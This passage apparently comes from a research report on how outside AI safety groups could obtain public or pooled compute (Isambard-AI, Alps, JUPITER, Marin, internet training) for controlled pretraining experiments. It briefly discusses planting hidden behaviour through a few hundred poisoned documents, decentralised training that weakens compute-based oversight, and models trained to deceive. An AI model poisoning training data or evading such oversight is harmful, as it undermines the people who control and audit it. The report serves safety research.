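| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 37 days |
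| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 8 years |

The estimate in the first row is slightly optimistic. The 20,000 GPU-hours that Tice and colleagues needed for each run would take four hours on 5,000 chips, which implies 32% utilisation. A small model would also be hard to spread efficiently over so many chips. Even so, the whole machine could in principle repeat their four-model comparison in less than a day.

### Why projects get a small part of it

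Isambard-AI had about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, and every call for applications drew requests for more time than was available. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that start-ups alone requested more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months, across over 200 applications. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips would provide about 48 million a year if they ran without a break.

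The operators also put fast access ahead of total utilisation so that many researchers can work interactively, according to slides published by ExCALIBUR (2024), a British supercomputing programme. A single long run across most of the chips would conflict with that aim because everyone else would have to wait.

Newcomers can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, half of what Tice and colleagues used for one run. The largest open awards are in the *AIRR compute opportunity* run by UKRI, the British agency that funds most public research, and range from 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours over six or twelve months. The maximum equals about 11 days of the whole machine, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation, slightly more than it took to pretrain Nemotron 3 Super.

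A safety group would not be an obvious choice for an award. UKRI asks for work in fields such as materials science, fusion, medical research and quantum technology. A safety project could perhaps qualify under "AI for scientific discovery", which includes new algorithms, but reviewers score each proposal partly on how well it fits the priorities. The reviewers are other applicants, and UKRI uses a partial lottery to choose among strong proposals. The government can also pause a project for urgent national work. A team that saves checkpoints would keep its results, but the delay could make it miss a deadline or use up its staff funding, which the award does not provide.

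One project on Isambard-AI seems to have far exceeded these limits. The University of Bristol describes Pleiades 2, a medical model from the company Prima Mente, as having 100 billion parameters and training on 80 trillion tokens. By the standard formula, that would take 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 34 times what the company could get from its million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. Either each token passes through only a small part of the model, or one of the published figures is wrong. The description isn't good evidence that Isambard-AI has hosted a run of that size.

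### Apertus: a large run from start to finish

Switzerland's Alps supercomputer is a much better-documented test case. It has 10,752 GH200 chips and serves many scientific fields, including weather forecasting. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre used it to train Apertus, a pair of open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained each model on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages.

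The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), puts the larger model's training at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 6 million GPU-hours, which would cost $12 million at $2 an hour. The training used 2,048 to 4,096 GH200 chips, at most 38% of those in Alps. The chips averaged about 32% of their peak speed, the same as in the runs by Tice and colleagues.

The 6 million GPU-hours exclude failures, downtime and model loading. At the best measured speed, 723 tokens a second per chip, 4,096 chips would process 15 trillion tokens in 59 days, but the Swiss team estimates that it would realistically take 90. At that realistic rate, 5,000 chips would take 74 days, twice the 37 days calculated above for Isambard-AI. A run planned from a chip's peak speed will probably take twice as long as calculated.

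*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that large-scale pretraining lasted from March to early August 2025, starting with the 70-billion-parameter model. Something failed every few hours. The team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full scale, so that a crash would erase little work.

Most of the problems were unrelated to the model's design. Other users' jobs slowed the shared disks, so training speed varied from run to run until the team moved its data to faster storage. A bug in the Linux kernel crashed machines during long jobs. The kernel's developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest version approved for Alps still contained it. Another bug, in Nvidia's software for preparing code to run on its chips, rarely showed up in small tests but made large jobs almost certain to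 crash at the start.

Large jobs are so fragile because they need every part to work at once. When the team later tried reinforcement learning, two programs on the same node (a group of four chips) sometimes picked the same communication channel and crashed. This happened about 0.6% of the time at small scale. If each node runs that risk independently, the chance of at least one crash on 256 nodes is

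1 − 0.994²⁵⁶ ≈ 79%

which is close to the 78% that Coles and colleagues report. The team had to fix the fault in the RL software itself. After that and much tuning of memory use, RL jobs ran for 18 to 24 hours without interruption. Outside researchers who want to know whether a pretraining intervention survives realistic RL would meet the same kind of problem, because much of the public RL software has had little use on large supercomputers.

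The run also had to share Alps with other users. Preparing the text slowed the file system for them. A storm interrupted the cooling system, which uses lake water, and teams competing for a supercomputing prize needed the machine at the same time. The operators had software to move nodes between groups of users, so they could lend Apertus extra chips before a deadline and keep it running slowly when other work had priority.

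### What Apertus shows about safety experiments

Apertus included a pretraining intervention called Goldfish loss, meant to stop the models from reciting their training text. It leaves selected tokens out of the training objective. Because a model never has to predict those tokens, it should be unable to reproduce a passage exactly. The Apertus team tested this by inserting extracts from old books into the corpus up to 128 times each. Even with 128 copies, the models' continuations were no closer to the originals than for extracts they had never seen.

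The method failed for some famous texts, including the Bible and the US Constitution, which also appear in many places on the web. The software selects which tokens to skip based on the 50 tokens before them, so copies with different line breaks have different gaps. A model trained on both copies can learn the whole passage. Of 10,672 extracts, 22 were strongly memorised, and all 22 were of this kind.

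The extracts that the team never inserted were a good control for repetition. But the team didn't train a 70-billion-parameter model without Goldfish loss, so the experiment can't show how much of the result is due to Goldfish loss. Training that model would have taken another 6 million GPU-hours.

Apertus is also weaker than its size suggests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the 70-billion-parameter base model scored 65%, against 76% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 72% for OLMo 2 32B, an open model with less than half as many parameters. The smaller Apertus model scored 62%, fewer than four points below the larger one, which used about nine times as much compute. An exam in English understates the abilities of a model built for many languages, but a safety team that needs a capable model for its experiment would have to match developers' data and methods as well as get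 access to the chips.

In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) continued training the Swiss 70-billion-parameter model on about 2 trillion more tokens, which by the standard formula takes an eighth of the original compute. They published checkpoints, data recipes and code, so a safety group could train two branches from the same model, one with an intervention and one without. At the original run's efficiency, two branches of that length would take about 1.5 million GPU-hours, just over the largest open award on Isambard-AI. The branches could not test the effect of removing text from pretraining.

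### JUPITER

JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, is Europe's most powerful public machine. According to slides from a workshop at ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, it has about 24,000 GH200 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI. At 40% utilisation, the whole machine could repeat Grok 4's training in about 20 months. With overheads like those on Alps, it could repeat the larger Apertus run in about 15 days.

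Some access programmes suit pretraining. In January 2025, the German federal and state governments launched a competition offering time on JUPITER to research groups and companies developing new generative models, according to AIwire's *JUPITER Supercomputer to Power AI Research in New Gauss AI Compute Competition* (2025). Before that, an early-access programme chose 18 German and 15 European projects.

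JUPITER is also the training machine for one of 19 European AI Factories, which offer computing and expert help to companies, scientists and public bodies (ISC, *The JUPITER AI Factory*, 2026). JARA's *Europe's AI Booster* puts this factory's funding at about €55 million and lists its main fields as healthcare, energy, climate change, education and the public sector. AI safety is not on that list, and no share of JUPITER appears to be reserved for it. An ordinary share could still provide a lot of computing, since 1% of the machine for a year is 2.1 million GPU-hours.

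### The planned machines

The European Union also plans AI gigafactories, which would be much larger than its existing AI Factories. In November 2026 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said there would be seven, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. When the Commission proposed them in February 2025, each site was to have around 100,000 of the latest AI chips. That is about €4.3 billion per site, or €43,000 per chip, which would also have to cover the buildings, power supply and networks.

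A site of that size would be the first European public project able to host a frontier-scale run. If it used the same Blackwell chips as the planned American machine Solstice, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about two months, or GPT-6 Astra's in about four.

It is much less clear who would get that time. The Commission wants companies of all sizes and researchers to use the gigafactories, but it expects private investors to pay much of the cost, and they will want paying customers. No firm opening dates, rules for dividing the time, or promise of a share for safety research appear to be public. The British guarantee to the AI Security Institute shows that a government can make such a promise.

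Britain plans to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030, from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS". That unit measures faster, less precise arithmetic, which gives figures about four times higher than the 16-bit speeds used so far. If the new capacity were all in one machine, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about five months. But the government intends to use a mixture of supercomputers and rented cloud computing. Twentyfold growth over five years also works out to only about 1.8-fold a year, while frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. A separate national supercomputer in Edinburgh, planned for 2027, will be shared between AI and scientific simulation.

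### How large could a controlled experiment be?

Each training run by Tice and colleagues took a measured 20,000 GPU-hours on chips of the same generation, which makes one run a convenient unit. The table divides several amounts of computing time among the models an experiment needs, and gives the size of each model's training run as a multiple of that unit.

| Computing time | GPU-hours | Two arms, one seed each | Two arms, three seeds each |
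|---|---|---|---|
| Geodesic's time in early 2026 | 250,000 | 6 times | 2 times |
| Largest open award on Isambard-AI | 1.4 million | 35 times | 12 times |
| A project the size of the larger Apertus run | 6 million | 150 times | 50 times |
| A tenth of JUPITER for a year (hypothetical) | 21 million | 525 times | 175 times |

The second row shows the largest allocation a British group could hope to win today through an open competition. It would give an intervention model and a control model each a little under half the compute of Nemotron 3 Super, if nothing went wrong and the team needed no trial runs. The third row would give each model nearly twice Nemotron's compute, but it would need the kind of national commitment that Switzerland made to Apertus. Even the last row would give each model only about a fortieth of Grok 4's compute.

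The gigafactories could shorten large training runs considerably. Training two models with a tenth of Grok 4's compute each would take about four months on all of JUPITER, but about 12 days on one gigafactory with Blackwell chips. A safety group would need far more people to use an allocation on a gigafactory well. Xu and colleagues list a core team of 23 for Apertus 1.5, while Geodesic had three researchers when it applied for seed funding.

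## Could many institutions pool their computers for one shared run?

Universities, laboratories and volunteers have pooled resources for large pretraining runs, though never at frontier scale. Some groups share the work and decisions for a run on one machine, and others connect chips in many places over the internet. In August 2026 a non-profit began an openly documented run on one cluster that would use about 1/185 of Grok 4's training compute. The largest finished run over the internet used about 1/1,000 of Grok 4's compute. A safety group gains little from joining such a run unless it can change the training before the run starts and compare the result with a control.

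### BLOOM

BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, came out in July 2022. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the project began when GENCI, the French agency for national supercomputing, granted it time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer. Hugging Face and language researchers in France started the collaboration, BigScience, and soon opened it to others. More than 1,200 people registered and hundreds contributed work directly, but they did not pool their computers.

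Working groups divided up the decisions, and participants wrote an ethical charter to guide them. *BigScience* (2022), a case study, reports that keeping the collaboration informal made it easier for company researchers to join without much oversight from their employers. It also acknowledges that just training a multilingual model would have taken far fewer people. Much of the effort went into other outputs, including a dataset of more than 60 multilingual corpora and a licence for open models, which *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) lists among the main results.

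BigScience trained BLOOM on about 366 billion tokens, which takes 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the standard formula, or 17 times the compute for one of the 6.9-billion-parameter safety models. BigScience researchers later fine-tuned BLOOM to follow instructions and used the result to study how well training on English tasks carries over to other languages. They needed only the finished model for that work, but a pretraining experiment would have required a second model for comparison, and BigScience trained only one of that size. Outsiders could influence the corpus by joining a working group, but nobody could have measured the effect on the model.

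### The Trillion Parameter Consortium

The Trillion Parameter Consortium is a larger alliance, but it doesn't appear to have a shared run. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *New international consortium formed to create trustworthy and reliable generative AI models* announced it as a group of national laboratories, universities and companies building large models for science. Argonne National Laboratory's *Trillion Parameter Consortium* says the group has grown to over 80 organisations and that its aims include trustworthiness and "goal alignment".

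The members share expertise, tools and workflows, while partners such as the Department of Energy's laboratories provide the supercomputers. The consortium seems to have no public procedure for proposing a change to a joint pretraining run. An outside safety group could use it to find partners with experience on Aurora or Frontier, but the group would probably still have to win computing time through the usual competitions.

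### Marin

Marin comes closest to what an outside researcher would want. David Hall and Percy Liang started it at Stanford in 2024, and Open Athena, a non-profit, now employs Marin's full-time engineers. The project invites anyone to try a new architecture, training algorithm or dataset.

Marin's procedure resembles that of a scientific journal that registers studies in advance. A researcher first posts a public description of the experiment with a prediction of the result, then submits code that runs a tiny version of the experiment and estimates the cost of the full one. If reviewers approve it, the full experiment runs, and the results go on the same public page. A safety group could propose a data filter this way, and could inspect the training data first, which it could not do at a private developer.

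Marin's flagship run is harder to influence. In August 2026 Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token, on about 18 trillion tokens. Pretraining was due to end on 1 December. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits a gift of computing from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, names the colleagues who led work on the training recipe and ran the experiments that settled the data mixture. An outsider with a safety intervention would have had to persuade this ten-person team months before training began, and Open Athena's announcement doesn't mention any safety experiment.

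Training a second model as a control would also take a lot of compute. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) puts the run at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 11 Nvidia systems with 792 chips in all. Three months on those chips is about 1.7 million GPU-hours, and the control would need as many again. Judging by Nvidia's specifications, the chips would average only about a sixth of their peak speed.

An experiment on the scale of Marin's small models would be more realistic. Before the main run, Marin's team trained a scaling ladder of four models with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, which took about 1% of the compute. They noticed abnormal gradients, a sign that training might become unstable, and changed the training objective to keep it stable. A safety group could train the same ladder with an intervention and use Marin's ordinary ladder as the control. That would take about as much compute as training a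 single model in the study by Tice and colleagues. At $2 per H100-hour, it would cost between $40,000, if the chips averaged 40% of their peak speed, and $90,000, if they averaged 17%.

Marin's public forecasts could partly replace a full-size control too. The team used runs 300 times smaller to predict the flagship model's score on Paloma, a test of how well a model predicts text. Hall reports that an earlier Marin model, with 129 billion parameters, came within 1% of its predicted loss. If a filter pushed a large model's loss well outside such a margin, researchers could detect the damage without training a second model. But the forecast covers general text prediction, not deception or knowledge of pathogens. Open Athena also planned to keep improving the flagship model during training, so any gap between forecast and result will partly reflect those changes.

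Marin has also started to publish the later stages of training. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) describes Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, and estimates that it is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Feuer says that very little good RL data is public and that open RL software lags behind what frontier developers use. A safety group using Marin to test whether an intervention survives RL would face both problems.

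### A "CERN for AI"

At CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva, European governments share the cost of accelerators that none of them would build alone, and university teams from many countries run experiments. An AI equivalent could give outside safety researchers a frontier-scale machine and a say in what to test on it. Nobody has built one, and most proposals for one have a different purpose.

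The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* argues that competing in large general-purpose models takes more investment than any one European player can make. It quotes Ursula von der Leyen's pledge to set up a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. The centre's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* suggests buying about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, each of which contains two GPUs. If they worked as one machine at 40% utilisation, they could repeat Grok 4's training in about two weeks.

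European institutions have discussed more modest versions. EMBL's *A European strategy for AI in science* (2025) links the idea to RAISE, a European Commission proposal for shared AI resources for scientists. In CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens call for a single centre and warn against diluting or repackaging the concept. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) concludes that Europe and other middle-sized powers could probably train frontier models within a few years by coordinating their existing and planned computers, but would need much more investment to keep up.

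A centre built to compete with private developers would share some of their reasons for refusing safety experiments, so its charter would have to reserve computing time for outside experiments.

Critics doubt that the idea will get far enough for this to matter. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, supports the idea but says its biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and governments. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that only unrealistic versions, such as a pause combined with a merger of all the companies, would make AI much safer. It recommends a treaty with red lines, followed by an inspection agency, on the grounds that the bottleneck is enforcement and political will, not research. That is a reasonable objection to a centre meant to end the race between companies, but a centre that only ran large controlled experiments would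 have a smaller job and could do it without the companies' cooperation.

### How training over the internet works

Google DeepMind researchers found a way for sites to combine their results far less often than after every step. Their method, DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication training), works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for several hundred steps, on its own share of the data.
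3. Each site subtracts the parameters it started with from the ones it ended with, and sends this accumulated change to the others.
4. The sites average the changes, and a second optimiser, called the outer optimiser, applies the average to the shared model.
5. Every site takes the new shared model, and the cycle repeats.

In its simplest form, the fourth step is

new parameters = old parameters + α × average change

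where α controls the size of the update. With α = 1, the new model is just the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also uses momentum, which means that it carries part of the direction of earlier rounds into the current one.

The hypothetical two-site, trillion-parameter run from the NAIRR discussion illustrates the saving. It has 238,500 steps, and each site sends 2 terabytes per exchange.

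| | Exchange after every step | Exchange after every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exchanges | 238,500 | 477 |
| Data sent by each site | 477,000 terabytes | 954 terabytes |
| Sending time at 100 gigabits a second | 14.5 months | 21 hours |
| Sending time at 60 megabits a second | 2,000 years | 4 years |

The last row uses a typical home upload speed, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Fewer exchanges would be enough for two supercomputer centres, but home connections need compression as well. A newer method, SparseLoCo, sends only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. Each takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. Sending all 4,096 changes at 32 bits each would take

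(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146 times as much data

Each site saves what it didn't send and adds it to the next round's changes, so small but persistent changes eventually get through.

DiLoCo is not mathematically equivalent to ordinary training, because the sites' models drift apart between exchanges and averaging them wastes some of the work. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) found in *DiLoCo* that eight workers did as well as fully synchronised training with 1/500 of the communication. But Epoch AI infers from later measurements in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute, and that if the trend continued, a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a centralised one. The penalty would be small if a handful of universities pooled their computers,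 but it would become serious with a crowd of volunteers.

DiLoCo also needs every site to hold a full copy of the model, which rules out most home computers. Pluralis, a company that organises public training runs, gives each computer only a few of the model's layers. The computers compress intermediate results about a hundredfold and pass them from one group of layers to the next.

### The largest runs so far

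| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens) | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved sites |
| Consilience, Nous Research (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved sites |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with suitable chips |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone |
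| Pluralis-13B (2026) | 13 billion | 62 billion | 5 × 10²¹ | Anyone |

The company 0G Labs says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model before Covenant-72B, according to CryptoDiffer's *0G Labs Begins Public Retrain of 107B Parameter AI Model* (2026). The run wasn't necessarily larger, because compute also depends on the number of training tokens.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of a large internet run. Participants alternated 20 minutes of training with about 70 seconds of exchanging changes to the model, so the chips were busy about 94% of the time. The model scored 67% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, compared with 66% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on nearly twice as many tokens, but it scored lower than Llama on several other tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that people would have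 been happy with such a model in 2023 or 2024.

Using a lot of compute doesn't guarantee a capable model. The Consilience checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24% on the same exam, where guessing gives 25%. Nous Research describes the run in *The Next Phase of Psyche* as a successful test of its network, Psyche, and says it will now concentrate on model quality.

These networks also relied less on volunteers with ordinary computers than it may seem. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight B200s, which are data-centre chips, and about 17 participants contributed to an average round. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs, took part in Pluralis-8B over 40 days. But a snapshot of Pluralis' public dashboard, also called *Agora*, showed that the company itself was operating 92% of the computing power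 during the run. The network got 63% as much training from each unit of computing power as a centralised set of H100s would have.

Matching the compute used to train Covenant-72B would cost about $670,000 in rented H100s, assuming $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation. That is a little less than the Manifund applicants requested. The largest open award on Isambard-AI would provide about four times as much compute, so a safety group that can win time on a public machine doesn't yet need to pool computers over the internet to run a larger experiment. Pooling makes more sense for groups that have their own chips but no money to rent a cluster.

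### How far could it grow?

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because the networks would have to attract enormous numbers of chips.

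It used two earlier networks to estimate the limits. Folding@home, in which volunteers donated computing time to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. At that rate, 100 days would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1/25 of Grok 4's training compute. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same investment in AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra. Folding@home is the better comparison for a safety experiment because Bitcoin's operators bought their machines to make a profit, and a control model has little commercial value.

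Growth seems to have slowed since then. Covenant-72B took only about 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience, while GPT-6 Astra widened the gap with the frontier to about 2,000-fold. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes its September 2026 run, which used less compute than the one before, as a systems test. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells blockchain services, reported that the network behind Covenant-72B planned to attempt a trillion-parameter model in May. No finished model appears to be public.

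Reinforcement learning (RL) may suit pooled computers better than pretraining does. Most of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which each computer can do on its own with a slightly outdated copy of the model. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, more than 800 nodes generated attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model, using about four times as much compute as the machines that updated it. Outside researchers who want to know whether the effects of a pretraining intervention persist after RL could share that part of the computation. But Prime Intellect ran the larger INTELLECT-3 in one place, so it is not yet clear that the method works at larger scales.

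### Would a pooled run make a good experiment?

Nobody can repeat an open internet run exactly, because the participants change. During Covenant-72B, fewer people took part than expected, so the team held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps to reach its token target. Later, when progress stalled, it reduced the size of the outer updates. These decisions made sense for producing a model, but a control arm trained a few months later would have different participants and need different adjustments. Avraham and colleagues found that Pluralis-8B stayed close to a centralised reference run despite 669 arrivals and 607 departures. That is good evidence that the loss is stable, but a small difference in loss could still accompany a difference in behaviour.

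Institutions could avoid most of this by training separate models and pooling the results. Suppose three universities each have 500,000 GPU-hours. Each trains two models from the same seed, one with the intervention and one without, and each university uses a different seed. Each model gets about 12 times as much computing time as a run by Tice and colleagues, and the experiment has three seeds per arm. Differences in hardware between the universities affect both models in a pair, so they largely cancel out. The universities can advise each other during training, but their computers don't need to exchange anything. A joint run using the same total hours would produce one model with six times the compute of each of these, but no control model to compare it with.

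Nous Research plans to do several smaller runs in parallel on Psyche, each changing one thing relative to a control model. It wants to find the best recipe for a future model, but the same setup would work for testing a safety intervention.

Faulty or dishonest participants are a bigger problem when anyone can join. According to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), an early volunteer run admitted only approved computers and assumed that all their calculations were correct. Covenant-72B instead used a program that measured whether each participant's change reduced the model's loss, and penalised participants whose change helped more on random data than on their assigned data. The program also limited the influence of unusually large changes. An average of about 24 participants submitted changes in each round, and the program accepted about 17.

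Such checks protect the model's general ability, which is not enough for a safety experiment. Souly and colleagues planted a hidden behaviour in models with a few hundred poisoned documents, and a participant could add that many to the assigned data and still reduce the loss. In a filtering experiment, a careless participant who trained on the unfiltered corpus could put back the knowledge that the others had removed. Known institutions with a contract, a shared copy of the data and saved logs are much easier to trust than anonymous contributors.

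Everyone in a shared run must also accept the same training recipe. A university that joins to get a good medical model will not want to filter out virology, and participants paid in cryptocurrency have little reason to train a deliberately misaligned model. Narrow insertions that share a run with other experiments would be easier to agree on. The partnership also has to last until the work is done. BlockEden.xyz reports that the founder of Covenant AI left the network in April 2026, a month after the model's release, accusing one of the network's founders of controlling it centrally. Others restarted the software from public code, but a research group halfway through its second arm would have lost the team that knew how to run the software.

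Pooling also spreads the ability to train large models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large data centres are easy for governments to find and belong to a few companies. Better methods for training over the internet would weaken oversight that relies on this, and a safety group that helped to improve them would also help people who want to avoid regulation. The immediate danger is small because these runs are at 1/2,000 of the frontier's scale.

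A more practical concern is who holds the trained model. Under DiLoCo, every site has a full copy, so if the model were trained to deceive, or to know a great deal about pathogens, every participant would have it. Pluralis designed its system so that contributors hold only fragments, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* describes a way to prevent them from assembling the whole model. But safety researchers need the complete model to examine its internal activity and fine-tune it. Someone would have to hold a copy for them, and the other participants would have to trust that person or institution with it.

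## Which safety experiments would justify a dedicated large run?

A large run is worth its cost only if its result could change what someone does. Pretraining one model the size of Nemotron 3 Super costs about $2.5 million, and outside researchers could get at most a few runs of that size on public machines. Of the experiments researchers have proposed, the strongest candidate is a comparison of models trained with and without data on a dangerous subject. Training a model without any text that discusses consciousness is the weakest, because it is unclear who would act differently because of the result.

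### What a result is worth

Decision theorists compare the outcome of choosing now with the outcome of choosing after a test:

value of information = expected outcome when deciding after the result − expected outcome when deciding now

In an invented example, a pretraining intervention has a 40% chance of working at frontier scale. A developer that adopts it gains 100 if it works and loses 30 if it fails, perhaps because the company relaxed other safeguards. Adopting it untested is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 30 = 22 on average. After a perfect test, the developer would adopt it only if it worked, which is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40 on average. The test is therefore worth 40 − 22 = 18, so a run costing 10 is worth buying.

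If smaller runs have already raised the chance of success to 80%, adopting the intervention untested is worth 74, and a perfect test raises that only to 80. The same run is then worth 6, which is less than the 10 it still costs.

| Chance that it works | Best choice without a test | Value of that choice | Value after a perfect test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Reject | 0 | 5 | 5 |
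| 23% | Either | 0 | 23 | 23 |
| 40% | Adopt | 22 | 40 | 18 |
| 80% | Adopt | 74 | 80 | 6 |

With these payoffs, a run costing 10 makes sense only if the chance of success is between 10% and 67%, so the most promising idea may not be the one that most needs a large test.

Real tests make mistakes. If a run gives the right answer with probability *a*, whether or not the intervention works, then at a 40% chance of success

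value of the test = 58*a* − 40

A run that gives the right answer 90% of the time is worth about 12, and one that is right 80% of the time is worth about 6. At 69% or below, the run is worth nothing, because the developer would do better to adopt the intervention whatever the result. Using only one seed per arm could easily make the result too unreliable to justify the run's cost.

### Choosing what to run

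The calculation suggests that a proposal should offer some evidence that the effect depends on size, and that the answer at large scale should still be uncertain. If a scaling ladder or continued training can settle the question, the large run adds little.

The value of a run also depends on whether anyone will act on the result. If the developer in the example had only a 50% chance of doing so, the perfect test would be worth 9, less than the run costs. A run is worth more when several studies can use its models. For example, a pair of models worth 6 to each of three separate decisions is worth 18 in total.

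Finally, the run produces a model that could cause harm, and the expected harm should be added to the cost of the run. A 1% chance of a leak that does 1,000 units of damage adds 10 units, as much as the run in the example costs.

The table below gives rough prices for four candidate experiments at $2 per GPU-hour, assuming 40% utilisation for pretraining and 10% for RL. Each model is the size of Nemotron 3 Super, except in the consciousness experiment, which follows its proposers' design.

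| Experiment | Arms | Compute per arm (FLOP) | Cost with one seed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With and without a dangerous subject | 2 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | $5 million |
| Without text about AI misalignment | 3 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | $7.5 million |
| Conditions that may produce misalignment | 2, from one base model | 1.8 × 10²⁴ of RL | $20 million |
| Without talk of consciousness | 3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | $13 million |

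### Twin models with and without a dangerous subject

One twin model would train on an ordinary corpus and the other on the same corpus without documents about, for example, biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models. They call for tests on larger, more capable models and for scaling trends that would help practitioners estimate how well filtering works as models improve. Training each version with three random seeds would raise the price to about $15 million.

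A developer needs this experiment to decide whether to publish the weights of a strong model on the grounds that it lacks dangerous knowledge, because weights can't be taken back once people have downloaded them. A developer doesn't need it to decide whether to filter. Filtering of the kind tested in *Deep Ignorance* costs little and does little damage, so the developer loses little if it doesn't work. In the invented example, cutting the loss from 30 to 5 would cut the value of the perfect test from 18 to 3.

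If the filtered twin still lacked the removed knowledge, even with a search tool and after a well-funded attempt to retrain it, the case for publishing its weights would be much stronger. If it could infer that knowledge from the biology left in its corpus, the developer would need to keep the weights private or find another safeguard. Both outcomes are plausible because filtering has so far had a larger effect in larger models, but this trend may reverse in more capable ones. Continued training cannot show which outcome would occur.

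The unfiltered twin would be about as dangerous as existing open-weight models of its size. The removed documents may be a greater hazard, because the filter collects the most relevant papers in one place. O'Brien and colleagues worked only with existing stand-in data about biological threats and still decided not to release what their filter removed.

The choice of machine also limits which data a team can use. *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026) lists information barred from the Department of Energy's leading supercomputers, including anything about the development of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Published virology papers might be acceptable, but a team would have to settle that with the computing centre first. Using medicine as a stand-in, as Rathi and Radford did, would avoid the weapons rule and could still show whether the trend reverses.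 The list also includes personally identifiable information, which any large collection of web pages contains.

### A model that never read about AI misalignment

Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from a small model's training data and saw fewer misaligned answers, but their filter also removed a lot of unrelated text. A larger test should therefore compare three models: one trained on the full data, one trained with text about AI misalignment removed, and one trained with the same amount of text on other subjects removed instead. All three would then go through the same post-training, including RL on difficult tasks, which would add to the cost.

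The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed a more thorough version for developers to run. It would remove all transcripts of AI systems and all discussion of how systems since 2020 behave from the training data. It would also omit most alignment training, but keep everything that makes the model capable. Developers have adjusted their alignment methods over many generations of models, and each generation has left traces in the next one's training data. Training a model without those traces would show what the basic training process produces by itself.

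If the filtered model still deceived people or sought power after RL, stories about AI could not be the main cause, and developers should concentrate on the RL tasks. If only the unfiltered models did so, changing the corpus would make sense. The experiment would help developers make an important choice about where to direct their effort, and the models involved are no more hazardous than ordinary ones.

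A matched pair of models already exists, though it was built for another purpose. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a language model trained only on pre-1931 text. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, and the team also trained a modern twin with the same architecture and compute. By the standard formula, each took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly as much as one of the small safety models. The older corpus contains no modern debate about AI, but it also lacks everything else written in the nearly 100 years since, so a difference between the twins could have many causes.

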